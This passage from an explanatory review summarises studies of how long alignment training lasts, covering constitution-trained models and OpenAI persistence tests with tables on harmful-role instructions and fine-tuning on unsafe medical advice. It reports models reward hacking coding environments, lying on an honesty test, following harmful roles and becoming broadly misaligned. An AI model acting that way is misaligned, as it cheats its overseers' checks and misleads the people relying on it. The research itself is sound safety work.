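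Some effects did last outside the rewarded behaviour. On text tasks unlike the coding environments, the constitution-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model after the same training. After the training on harmful requests, their rate of lying on a separate honesty test barely rose, while the original model's increased. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found alignment training durable because the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite behaviour.

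All these results come from one moderately sized model. The reward was also unusually one-sided, because every coding environment was exploitable and half of the requests in the first experiment used the mathematical disguise. A weaker or less frequent reward might have taken much longer to overcome the constitution.

### OpenAI's persistence tests

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), report more durable results from rewarding good behaviour. At OpenAI, they replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-training mixture with conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average across all 53 was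 9.1 percentage points higher.

The persistence test began each conversation with an instruction to adopt a harmful role. The scores below are averages over five health and mental-health evaluations, and higher is better.

| Instruction | Baseline | With beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give unacceptable mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
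| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical role lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 points and that of the model given beneficial training by 0.119. Both models gained about equally from the helpful role, so the beneficial training had not simply made the model ignore role instructions. However, this test changed the setting without changing the models' parameters.

In the harder test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They compared the beneficially trained model with one that had not yet received any reinforcement training. The table shows how far each score fell.

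| Evaluation | Before reinforcement training | With beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The beneficial training gave little protection on HealthBench, which tests what the fine-tuning taught, but it protected the model much better against the spread of misalignment to other subjects. Khursheed and colleagues found the same pattern. The insecure-code experiment is also consistent with it, since the suppressed models there resisted a broad side effect of what they were learning.

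Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning comparison cannot show what caused the model's resistance. The comparison model had no reinforcement training, so any long run of reinforcement training might have produced the same resistance, even without the beneficial conversations. If so, a hacking habit acquired during a long run could be just as hard to remove.
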